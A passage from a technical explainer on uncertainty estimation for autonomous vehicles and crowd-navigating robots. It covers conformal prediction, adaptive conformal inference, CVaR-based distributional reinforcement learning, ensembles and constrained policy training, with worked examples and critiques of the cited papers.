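Suppose engineers collect the 99 errors on a quiet campus and then send the robot to a railway station at rush hour. The new error is more likely to have rank 95 than rank 5, so coverage falls below 90%, and the theorem does not limit how far it can fall.

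Exchangeability can also fail when the location stays the same. Successive errors for one pedestrian resemble each other, so calibrating on one error from each of 99 encounters is much safer than calibrating on 99 errors from a single encounter. Retraining the policy can also make the old errors out of date, as it can a wrapper's held-out data, because people react to how the robot moves.

### Average coverage and weak spots

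Suppose that 90% of encounters involve adults walking steadily, and the circle contains them 99% of the time. The other 10% involve running children, and the circle contains them 9% of the time. Average coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%, so the system meets its target even though the circle misses running children 91% of the time.

*Conditional coverage*, meaning 90% coverage in each situation separately, would fix this, but no useful method can guarantee it when situations vary continuously, as speeds and distances do. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for a forecast of a single number, any method with such a guarantee would have to return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. An exact combination of speed, distance and light never occurs twice in the data, so the data cannot be used to rule out that pedestrians behave wildly at that combination. Only an infinite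 region would be safe.

Engineers can achieve coverage within broad groups by dividing encounters into groups such as "walking" and "running" before they look at the errors, then calculating a separate radius for each group. Like the leaves of a wrapper's tree, each group needs enough data of its own. Three speeds, three light levels and three distances make 27 groups, which would require 2,673 encounters at 99 errors per group. Coverage within each group is still an average, so it may be lower for some kinds of encounter in that group.

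### A whole path

A planner usually needs forecasts for a whole path. If it uses 20 time steps and each circle has 99% coverage, the chance that at least one circle misses is at most 20 × 1% = 20%. This is the *union bound*, and it guarantees only 80% coverage for the whole path. The actual coverage depends on whether misses occur together. It would be about 82% if misses were independent and 99% if all 20 circles always missed together. With five pedestrians there are 100 circles, so the bound on the chance of a miss reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any coverage.

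Safe planning methods can compensate by making each circle larger. To guarantee 90% coverage of one pedestrian's whole path, a union bound requires each of the 20 circles to have 99.5% coverage. Calibrating a circle to that level takes at least 199 recorded prediction errors. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) used regions of this kind to steer a simulated mobile robot and a simulated car around other agents. The paper notes that the union bound may make the regions larger than necessary.

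The theorem allows any measure of error, so engineers can avoid this problem by recording the largest error along each of 99 past paths and using the 90th smallest as the radius. There is then a 90% probability that all 20 circles contain the pedestrian. The early circles will be too large because errors grow with time, but dividing each error by the typical error at that time step would mostly fix this.

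### Adjusting the radius during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that does not require exchangeability. *Adaptive conformal inference* resizes the region after every hit or miss. The version that is easiest to follow, from Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, changes the radius directly:

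rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η(mₜ − α)

Here rₜ is the radius at time t, mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target miss rate, and η is the step size. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05 m, a miss adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 m, and a hit removes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 m. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the radius is stable only if one forecast in ten misses.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a robot moving through crowds, with a separate radius for each pedestrian and each forecast time. The method compares a pedestrian's current position with the forecast made for that moment, so the error of a two-second forecast is known only after two seconds. It cannot measure the error while a pedestrian is hidden behind a bus.

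An engineer can reconstruct any radius from a count of misses, because adding up the updates gives

r = starting radius + η × (misses − α × forecasts)

If the radius starts at 0.50 m and 8 of the first 40 forecasts miss, it grows to 0.50 + 0.05 × (8 − 4) = 0.70 m. This calculation fully explains why the circle grew, but not why people moved unexpectedly.

The same sum leads to the guarantee. Suppose that errors never exceed B metres and the starting radius is between 0 and B. Once the radius is above B, no forecast can miss, so it shrinks. Once it is below zero, every forecast misses, so it grows. The radius therefore stays within a fixed range, which limits how far the number of misses can drift from its target. After T forecasts,

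|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT)

With B at 2 m and a step of 0.05 m, the right-hand side is 41/T. The bound is useless after 100 forecasts, at 41 percentage points, but it falls to 4.1 points after 1,000 and 0.41 after 10,000. It holds however people move, even if they try to fool the forecaster.

The original version adjusts the miss rate that it aims for and leaves the radius to follow:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

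It then sets the radius so that a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors fall within it. After a miss, αₜ falls and the radius grows. With a target miss rate of 10% and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, γ = 0.005, 23 misses in a row push αₜ below zero. The region then becomes infinite, and a robot that had to avoid it could not move. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which still uses this version, states the guarantee only for updates that let αₜ leave the range from 0 to 1. Engineers who cap the region to keep the robot moving therefore give up the guarantee.

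Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock market volatility, with a 90% target. They showed results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed method had clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage differed from 90% by no more than expected from chance, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. This is good evidence that the method adapts, but daily prices change much more slowly than a pedestrian's movements.

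### Several step sizes at once

Suppose pedestrians suddenly become harder to predict and the radius has to grow by 1 m. With a step of 0.05 m, this takes 23 misses in a row, or 2.3 seconds at ten forecasts a second. A step of 0.2 m needs only 6 misses, but then every isolated miss adds 0.18 m to the radius, and the vehicle may brake unnecessarily. The best step size depends on how quickly conditions change, which nobody knows in advance.

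In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) therefore run several copies of the method at once, each with its own step size, and call this dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI). Each copy receives a loss after each forecast. For a circle with a target miss rate of 10%, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the radius was too small and 0.1 times the excess if it was too large. If the error was 1.0 m, a copy with a radius of 0.8 m has a loss of 0.18, and one with a radius of 1.5 m has a loss of 0.05.

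The method then multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−c × loss), where c controls how quickly the weights change. If these two copies start with equal weights and c is 5, the larger circle's share rises to 66%. The method redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among all copies, so that a copy that did badly earlier can regain weight when conditions change. It then picks one copy at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and uses that copy's radius.

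The random choice makes the circles harder to explain, since the same history can produce different ones. An older method, AgACI, takes a weighted average instead, but it counts old losses as heavily as recent ones, so it can be slow to react to an abrupt change.

Yao and colleagues use DtACI in their robot. The loss formula printed in their paper appears to swap the two weights for a radius, which with a 10% target would favour circles that are too small. This may only be a misprint.

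All these rules widen the region only after misses have occurred. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani add a second model that predicts errors. They tested it on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target coverage of 80%, using a second model that had learned from errors in other states. In the worst ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the original intervals contained the true number twice, and the adjusted ones seven times. A delivery robot might similarly widen its circles shortly before a school closes, if its records showed more errors at that time.

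### What long-run coverage permits

Misses can happen many times in a row even when the long-run miss rate is correct. Suppose that the radius starts at 2 m and the robot makes 400 almost perfect forecasts for people who are standing still. Each hit removes 0.005 m, so the radius shrinks to about zero. Then a runner appears, and every forecast is wrong by just under 2 m. The next 45 forecasts miss while the circle grows back. The miss rate over all 445 forecasts is 10.1%, almost exactly the target, but every miss concerns the same runner. At ten forecasts a second, the circle is too small for 4.5 seconds, probably the whole encounter.

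Critics have also objected that the method can reach its target by alternating between regions that are too small and too large, without ever finding the right size. Gibbs and Candès accept this as a natural criticism of their original method and report that DtACI did not behave this way in their experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step size, the chance of covering the next outcome keeps swinging between values near 0% and near 100%, even if conditions never change. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and such extremes are probably rare when the steps are small. Shrinking the step size over time removes the swings but slows the response to later changes.

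A method can achieve high coverage with useless regions. For example, a method that returned the whole map nine times out of ten, and an empty region otherwise, would have 90% coverage in every situation. Reports of coverage therefore need to include the size of the regions.

### Choosing an action from a set

The planner still needs a rule for choosing an action given a region with known coverage, and the usual one is the *worst-case rule*. For each action, the planner finds the highest loss among the outcomes in the region, then takes the action for which this loss is lowest. If the region is a circle around a pedestrian, the vehicle may follow a path only if it would be safe for every position in the circle. If every available path crosses the circle, the vehicle stops, and the reason is easy to show on a map.

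The worst-case rule ignores everything outside the set, which can be a mistake if those outcomes are disastrous. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a correction. For an action a, let L_in be the highest loss inside the set and L_out the highest loss outside it. The planner should take the action with the lowest value of

L(a) = L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in)

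This is the highest expected loss that the coverage allows. At least 1 − α of the probability is inside the set, so the worst possible distribution puts 1 − α on the worst outcome inside and α on the worst outcome outside. If nothing outside is worse, the second term is zero and the worst-case rule remains. Earlier work had shown that the worst-case rule is optimal for someone who cares only about a fraction 1 − α of outcomes, but anyone responsible for a vehicle probably cares about the rest too.

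Wang and Dobriban tested their rule on photographs from BDD100K, a collection of driving images. An object detector estimated whether a person or vehicle was close ahead, whether a vehicle was close on the left, and whether one was close on the right, which gives eight possible outcomes. The actions were to keep going, turn left, turn right or stop. The penalty for a collision was 60. The penalty for turning was 3, plus 2 if the road ahead was free, and the penalty for stopping was 6 if the road was free and 2 if it was blocked.

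Suppose the set contains two outcomes, "all clear" and "blocked ahead only", so it excludes any outcome with a vehicle on either side. The table applies both rules to this set, with α at 5%.

| Action | Highest loss inside the set | Highest loss outside the set | L(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Turn left or right | 5 | 65 | 8 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the worst-case rule, the autonomous vehicle turns, because 5 is less than 6. Under the corrected rule, it stops, because the set is wrong up to 5% of the time and there may be another vehicle in the next lane. For this set, the two rules lead to different actions whenever α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

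In the experiment, the corrected rule had lower average losses than the worst-case rule on the same conventional prediction sets once α reached 3%. Wang and Dobriban's complete method, which also chooses the sets, made fewer critical mistakes (actions that led to a collision) than a complete method built around the worst-case rule. It also had a lower calculated worst-case loss, but this is weaker evidence because the corrected rule minimises that quantity. In a second experiment, on chest X-rays, the choice of rule made almost no difference with conventional sets until the researchers multiplied the losses for serious errors by ten. The correction therefore seems worthwhile mainly when rare errors are extremely harmful, as in driving.

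Wang and Dobriban call their driving test a toy experiment. It used still photographs, with closeness based on the size and position of objects in the image, and involved no moving vehicle or learned policy.

Choosing sets this way also makes them harder to interpret. For a planned action, the method keeps low-loss outcomes and drops high-loss ones, as long as the outcomes it keeps have enough total probability. If the planned action is to keep going, the set may consist of every outcome in which the road ahead is clear. A passenger who saw that "blocked ahead" was missing from the set would conclude that it was implausible, when the method had dropped it because of its high loss.

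The theory also assumes that coverage holds in every situation, which no useful method can guarantee, while the experiments used sets with average coverage. Suppose that a set contains only "all clear" and α is 5%. Continuing then scores 0.05 × 60 = 3 and stopping scores 6, so the vehicle continues. In situations where the set is wrong half the time, the expected loss from continuing could be as high as 30.

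## Uncertainty learned by the agent itself

Wrappers and conformal regions describe the errors of a perception system or a forecaster, not the outcome of a particular action for the vehicle. An agent can learn to estimate that outcome during training by comparing the returns it expects with the rewards it collects. The spread of its estimates can come from chance or from gaps in training, and it is difficult to tell which.

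### Learning a distribution of returns

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. Hoel and colleagues used a version that learns *quantiles*. The 10% quantile is the value that the return falls below in 10% of cases. Their network takes the situation and a fraction τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the τ-quantile of the return for each action, written Z_τ(s, a). Averaging over many values of τ gives the ordinary Q-value.

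After each step, the training procedure compares an estimate with a target:

δ = r + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and τ′ is a second random fraction. If δ is positive, the procedure raises the estimate with weight τ. If δ is negative, it lowers the estimate with weight 1 − τ. For the 10% quantile, a result below the estimate therefore has nine times the weight of one above it, and the estimate settles at the value that one result in ten falls below. Adaptive conformal inference finds its radius in a similar way, by balancing unequal upward and downward adjustments.

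Hoel and colleagues softened this rule for errors smaller than 10, which covers most errors when returns run from about −10 to 10. Within that range, larger errors also move the estimates more, so the estimates settle closer to the average than true quantiles would. The learned distributions are therefore probably narrower than the real ones.

### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

CVaR (*conditional value at risk*), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, follows from the quantiles:

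CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ Z_τ dτ, integrated from τ = 0 to α

Suppose that action A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, while action B always returns 7. A has the higher mean return, 8 compared with 7. In the worst 20% of A's outcomes, half return −10 and half return 10, so A's CVaR at that level is 0, while B's is 7. A has the higher CVaR only if α, the fraction of worst outcomes averaged, is above two thirds.

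Action A resembles the reckless crossing in light traffic, which had a value of about 3.5 in the earlier rough calculation, compared with 2.9 for a cautious crossing. Over the worst half of outcomes, the reckless crossing succeeds four times for every collision, so its value falls to (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) × 0.95¹⁶, or about 2.6. The cautious crossing's value is still 2.9, which is now the higher of the two.

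Simulations published by Hoel and colleagues in 2021 support this. In sparse traffic, training on the worst half of outcomes cut collisions from 10.8% to 0.1% and raised the average crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds, because the truck approached the hidden area slowly enough to stop if a car appeared. Both agents had learned that a collision was possible, so the difference came from the training objective, not better knowledge of the risk.

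A larger penalty for collisions might have had a similar effect. Hoel and colleagues object that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training and that complex reward functions are hard to balance. But by the rough calculation, raising the penalty from 10 to about 24 would have been enough here to make the cautious crossing better on average.

A practical drawback of CVaR is that engineers must train a new agent for each value of α. Suppose a truck can stop now for a return of 0 or drive on to a second decision, between a safe route that returns 1 and a gamble that returns 10 or −6 with equal probability. An agent trained on averages would gamble, so it learns the gamble's return distribution for driving on. If engineers then apply CVaR over the worst half, driving on scores −6 and the truck stops. An agent trained with CVaR from the start would drive on and take the safe route. Hoel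 and colleagues use a similar example to criticise an earlier driving experiment that lowered α only after training.

### Networks that disagree

Disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained for the same task, can reveal that a car is faster than any in the training data, which a single quantile network does not. The networks should agree where they had plenty of data and differ elsewhere, but networks trained on the same data can also agree because they make the same mistake.

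Hoel and colleagues encouraged disagreement in two ways. They added each new experience to each network's memory with a probability of only 50%, so the networks learned from different data. They also gave every network a *random prior*, a second network whose random parameters never change:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + βp_k(s, a)

Here f_k is the trainable part of network k, p_k is its fixed random part, and β sets the strength of the random part. Suppose the correct Q-value is 5 and the random parts of two networks contribute 2 and −3. Training brings the trainable parts to 3 and 8, so both totals are 5. In an unfamiliar situation, the random parts take new values that the trainable parts have not learned to offset, so the totals differ.

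This works only if the random parts are strong enough and there are enough networks. Hoel and colleagues chose ten networks and a β of 300. Neither choice mattered much in familiar traffic, but both affected how well the agent detected dangerous situations outside its training. An ensemble that does well in ordinary tests may therefore still fail to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

Ensembles are also expensive. On a desktop computer, the standard agent took 12 hours to train, the quantile agent 24, the ensemble 72, and the combination of quantiles and ensemble 96. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, proposed a cheaper alternative with one trained network, u, and one fixed random network, g. They treat g as if it were a correct value function and work out the reward that would make it so:

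r = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

They then train u on this artificial reward. If the data cover everything the policy will encounter, u learns to match g. Otherwise, the squared difference (u − g)² measures the uncertainty. Suppose g is 1 now and 2 at the next step, and γ is 0.7. The reward is then 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4. If the data cover what follows the next step, u learns the correct value of 2 there, and its value now is −0.4 + 0.7 × 2 = 1, which matches g. If the data stop at the next step and u is still 0 there, its value now is −0.4 and the squared difference is 1.96, so the agent is already uncertain because of a gap in the data that it has not yet reached.

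Many novelty scores that take little compute measure only whether the present input is familiar, so they cannot detect gaps in the agent's knowledge that lie ahead. Zanger and colleagues propose a measure that can, and prove that it equals the variance of an ensemble for networks of infinite width. It did about as well as large ensembles in simulated grid worlds where agents had to refuse tasks they could not perform. Grid worlds are very different from traffic, but detecting these gaps early would be useful for a vehicle that needs time to brake.

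### Ensemble Quantile Networks

Hoel and colleagues combined the two methods in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (EQN), an ensemble in which every network estimates a full set of quantiles. They calculate two variances for the action the agent prefers:

Aleatoric: Var_τ[E_k[Z_k,τ(s, a)]]

Epistemic: Var_k[E_τ[Z_k,τ(s, a)]]

They estimate the first by averaging each quantile over the networks and measuring how much the averages vary across quantiles. They estimate the second by averaging the quantiles within each network and measuring how much those averages vary across networks. The table gives an invented example with two networks and two quantiles, one for the worse half of outcomes and one for the better half.

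| Situation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Mean return | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden car | −4, 8 | −2, 6 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Speeding car | 7, 9 | −5, −3 | 2 | 1 | 36 |

A standard agent would assign a Q-value of 2 to both situations. The variances distinguish a familiar situation with random outcomes from one where the networks' predictions differ.

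The trained agent takes the action with the highest average return if the variance due to chance is below a limit σₐ² and the variance due to unfamiliarity is below a limit σₑ². Otherwise it uses a fallback policy, which stops the truck before the intersection. A log could record which variance exceeded its limit, and so whether chance or unfamiliarity made the truck stop.

Using both limits removed all collisions in dense traffic, but the truck took about 50% longer to cross. The table shows averages over five training runs per agent, each tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

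| Agent | Limits | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Combining the epistemic limit with the moderate aleatoric one added only 1.7 seconds, while tightening the aleatoric limit until collisions stopped added 23.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differ. However, the difference between 0.3% and 0.0% is only about three collisions per 1,000 episodes, and an agent with no collisions in 1,000 independent episodes could still have a true collision rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

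Engineers can adjust the limits after training, which they cannot do with CVaR. In the same traffic, a quantile agent without an ensemble had a collision rate of 0.2% both with CVaR over the worst 10% and with a limit on the variance, but it took 45.0 seconds to cross with CVaR and 39.2 seconds with the limit. However, a limit requires a safe fallback policy, and the right value for the limit depends on the reward scale, since doubling every reward would quadruple the variances.

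A second test used crossing cars that were faster than any in training. The researchers placed the truck near the intersection, where it had a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result, and gradually raised the cars' top speed. Without an epistemic limit, collisions rose considerably. A strict limit kept them close to zero, but more runs ended with the truck still waiting after 100 seconds. The limit also prevented the collision described earlier with the car at 23 m/s.

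The fallback policy works only while the truck can still stop. In this test, the truck started at 7 m/s and needed about 8 m to brake. If the uncertainty rises when less than that distance remains, the fallback policy uses the agent's own action when there is least reason to trust it.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of danger. An action that always caused a collision at the same moment would have no variance, so a limit on variance would not rule it out, although the agent would normally avoid it because of its low average return. A safe crossing can have a high variance if the waiting time is unpredictable, because later rewards count for less.

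### Risk-averse ensembles in 2026

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines CVaR with an ensemble to train a simulated car to cross intersections without traffic lights. A policy network sets the acceleration and steering, and the ensemble's five *critics*, which are networks with random priors, estimate the distribution of returns for its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes, averaged over the critics.

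Li and colleagues criticise switching to a fallback policy when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, because this approach depends on the scenario and on a hand-picked value. They instead use their uncertainty estimate to make a separate safety filter stricter or looser. This still requires two thresholds, but they set them at the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of observed uncertainties, so the thresholds do not depend on the reward scale.

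The table shows how often a run ended in a collision or the agent broke a traffic rule. All agents build on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm.

| Agent | Random destinations | Left turns in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.1% | 35.3% |
| With return distributions | 14.6% | 21.6% |
| With an ensemble | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| With a risk-averse ensemble of return distributions | 10.1% | 15.5% |
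| The same with the adjustable filter | 4.5% | 7.9% |

The risk-averse ensemble more than halved the standard agent's violations, and the filter roughly halved them again. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, the car got stuck in over 80% of runs. These figures come from three training runs per agent, and some varied considerably between runs. They can't be compared with the truck's collision rates because the car also had to steer and faced different traffic.

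Training the car to be more cautious helped only up to a point. When Li and colleagues trained on the worst 10% of outcomes, the car treated normal situations as dangerous and tended to freeze. Increasing the ensemble from three critics to five improved the results, but using seven or ten brought no consistent gain.

Li and colleagues also calculate both kinds of uncertainty from the worst outcomes only. Their epistemic estimate measures how much the critics disagree about CVaR, so it can detect disagreement about risk that EQN can miss. Suppose that one network predicts returns of −10 and 10 for the two halves of outcomes, and another predicts 0 for both. Their means are equal, so EQN's epistemic variance is 0, although only the first network predicts any risk. Their CVaRs over the worst half are −10 and 0, which gives a variance of 25.

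The aleatoric estimate, the average variance within each critic's worst outcomes, can fall as the danger grows. Suppose an action returns −10 after a collision and 10 otherwise. If the chance of a collision is 12.5%, half of the worst quarter of outcomes are collisions and the variance is 100. At 25%, all of them are collisions and the variance is 0. Training on CVaR still discourages such actions, but the filter could become looser as collisions become more likely. Real returns take more than two values, which should make the effect less extreme.

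The paper also gives a second formula for CVaR, the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. This formula matches the integral for continuous distributions but not for action A above. The 20% quantile of A is 10, so the second formula averages all of A's outcomes and gives 8 instead of 0.

The filter receives only the sum of the two variances. A high sum can make the car cautious, but a passenger cannot tell from the sum alone whether the cause is an unpredictable driver or an unfamiliar scene.

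### Can the two kinds be separated?

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) proposes four criteria for successfully separating the two types of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment and be higher in very different environments. When agents choose actions by drawing random samples from their estimates, those that sample from the epistemic distribution should learn faster and cope better with changed conditions than those that sample from the aleatoric distribution.

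They tested an ensemble and three other methods on three simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Dropout* switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output changes. *Deep kernel learning* adds a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. *Evidential networks* estimate how much training data resembles the current input. The table summarises their assessment of all four methods.

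| Criterion | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls with training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar states get higher uncertainty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster | Yes | Yes | Does not separate the two | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling copes better with change | Yes | Yes | Does not separate the two | Yes |

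The poor result for ensembles seems to contradict the truck simulations, in which epistemic uncertainty fell during training and revealed the fast cars. Random priors may explain the difference. Charpentier and colleagues describe their ensemble as independently trained networks without such priors, and the truck's ensemble became worse at detecting danger when its priors were too weak. The tests also differed. Charpentier and colleagues used states made of pure noise, while the fast cars changed only one feature of otherwise normal traffic. Evidential networks met all four criteria, but they were tested on only three small tasks, which is not enough evidence to recommend them for driving.

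Even a good method cannot completely separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to limited learning. The spread of a quantile network's predictions should represent chance, but where data are scarce it also reflects how little the network has learned. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, showed that most of the strongest risk differences implied by such distributions in simple video games were false, and that neither ensembling nor recalibration corrected them.

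Ensembles have the opposite problem, since they can miss ignorance that all their networks share. If no network receives a car's indicator lights as an input, they will all treat its turns as random. Each network also learns partly from its own estimates of later returns, so an error about a distant state can spread to earlier ones. Zanger and colleagues note that ensembles trained this way are less well understood in theory than those trained on fixed answers.

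### Recalibrated dynamics models

Some agents learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, and use it to simulate the results of their plans. An overconfident model can lead such an agent to overlook a collision. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a correction step:

1. Run the agent, record what happens, and set some of the records aside.
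2. Train the dynamics model on the rest.
3. For each record set aside, note the probability that the model gave to a value no higher than the actual one.
4. Fit a curve that converts each stated probability into the observed frequency.
5. Plan with the corrected model, collect new records and repeat.

Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that a crossing car will travel at most 12 m in the next second, but its 90% limits hold only 70% of the time. The curve changes the 90% to 70%, and the corrected 90% limit moves beyond 12 m. Unlike split conformal prediction, which corrects one region, this method corrects the whole distribution, but it guarantees calibration only with enough data.

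In a simulation based on sales from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, the correction reduced the combined number of spoiled and missing items by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793. The uncorrected agent had ordered too little. After the correction, spoilage more than doubled, from 3,148 to 7,466 items, but shortages fell from 17,358 to 9,327. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected agent reached near-optimal performance with half the experience of the previous best method.

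Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy. That value is an average over the states the policy visits, so getting it right does not guarantee a good choice in any particular state. A new policy can also make the correction outdated, just as it can make a wrapper's held-out data outdated, so the procedure repeats. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

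Recalibration has since become a standard reference in theoretical work. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes it as very common to assume that the model is calibrated, and cites recalibration as a way for neural networks to meet this assumption, at least for one-step-ahead predictions.

A single curve cannot distinguish icy roads from dry ones. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses a decision tree to group situations by speed, action and camera view, then applies conformal prediction within each group to scale the model's uncertainty. A car could learn from other icy roads that driving fast on ice is unpredictable, without testing the road ahead. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, so the calibration data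 must include ice, and ice must be equally slippery everywhere. Marques and Berenson tested the method on a simple simulated vehicle.

Longer forecasts are harder because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *HopCast* (2025) calibrates predictions over several steps, but in the paper's planning experiments, ordinary ensembles did better on two tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with a robot arm.

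Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that the uncertainty estimates in a published model of a four-legged robot were far too small. The model has five predictors, and training subtracts their disagreement from the reward to keep the policy away from uncertain predictions. Over 100 steps, larger disagreement usually came with larger errors (rank correlation 0.90). But only 4.6% of errors were smaller than the disagreement, compared with about 68% if the disagreement were a calibrated standard deviation.

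Singh identified several causes. The predictors share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. After each step, the software also feeds all five the same average prediction, so their differences cannot build up over time. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share rose from 4.6% to 33%. Each predictor's own estimate of chance was also faulty, because training minimises the average of (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the prediction, y the true value and σ the stated uncertainty. This is lowest when σ is zero, however large the prediction error.

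Multiplying the disagreement by a constant does not correct it, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 over 100 steps. Using a separate factor for each forecast length brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the expected 68%. Large errors were still too common, since only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations instead of 95%. On recordings that the models had not seen in training, the factors met their target in only 72 of 180 checks.

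Singh's tests cover one robot and one way of walking, and include no policy training, so the effect on the robot's behaviour is unknown. Ranking predictions correctly by uncertainty may be enough to steer a policy away from the least reliable ones, but a planner that needs to keep a certain distance from a pedestrian also needs uncertainty values on the right scale. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar states with its uncertainty just before a safety violation. If the two are equally high, an agent that stops when uncertainty is high will stop in the harmless states as well as the dangerous ones.

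## Training a policy to respond to uncertainty estimates

The truck at the intersection compared its variances with limits that engineers set after training. Engineers can also use an uncertainty estimate during training, so that the policy learns when to be careful. The table lists four places in training where they can use the estimate.

| Place in training | What the estimate changes | Example |
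|---|---|---|
| Observation | The policy's input | A robot receives the size of the error circle around each pedestrian |
| Cost with a limit | The behaviour that counts as risky | Entering a circle adds to a cost, and the average cost must stay within a limit |
| Value target | The value the agent learns for a situation | An unpredictable driver nearby lowers the value |
| Expert advice | Who selects the action during training | An expert takes over when uncertainty is high |

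Adding the estimate to the observation is easiest, because the learning algorithm stays the same. But the policy is then free to ignore it.

### A robot in a crowd

Yao and colleagues compared the first two options in simulation, using the robot whose error circles adapt after every hit or miss. It shares a 12 m square with 20 pedestrians and has 50 seconds to reach its goal at up to 1 m/s. The pedestrians ignore the robot, so it has to do all the avoiding. At each time step:

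1. A forecaster predicts each pedestrian's position one to five steps ahead.
2. Adaptive conformal inference gives each predicted position an error radius, with a target coverage of 90%.
3. A neural network receives the predictions and radii, everyone's current position, and the robot's own speed and goal. It learns how strongly each person affects the others and the robot.
4. The policy outputs a velocity.

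On a sample of pedestrian paths, the circles contained the true position 90.2% to 92.3% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. Coverage was poor for the first few steps after a pedestrian came into view, before the radius had adapted.

The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision, and 2 for every metre of progress towards the goal.

### A cost with a limit

Designers could simply subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot gets too close to someone, but they would not know in advance how often a given penalty would let that happen. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set the limit directly:

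maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ dₜ] ≤ D

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, dₜ is how far the robot has intruded into a danger area, and D is the limit for a whole episode. (Yao and colleagues print an equals sign, but the usual requirement is an upper limit.)

Each pedestrian has a danger area around their current position, with a fixed comfort margin of 0.25 m, and one around each of their next two predicted positions. The radius around a predicted position is the sum of the robot's radius, the person's radius and the uncertainty. If these are 0.2 m, 0.4 m and 0.5 m, the radius is 1.1 m, and a robot whose centre is 0.9 m from the predicted position intrudes by 0.2 m. If the uncertainty were 0.1 m, the radius would be 0.7 m and the robot would not intrude. To avoid a penalty, the robot must therefore keep a greater distance from people whose movements are less predictable. Only the deepest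 intrusion counts at each step, so an engineer can trace every penalty to one circle around one person.

Yao and colleagues limit intrusions instead of collisions because collisions are too rare to give the agent much feedback.

To enforce the limit, the agent learns one value function for reward and another for cost. An action's *advantage* is how far its expected result exceeds the policy's average, and training combines the two advantages:

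A = (A_reward − λA_cost) / (1 + λ)

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost of recent episodes is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a shortcut through the crowd has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. With λ at 0.25, the combined advantage is (2 − 0.75)/1.25 = 1, so training makes the shortcut more likely. Raising λ to 1 lowers the combined advantage to (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, so training makes the shortcut less likely.

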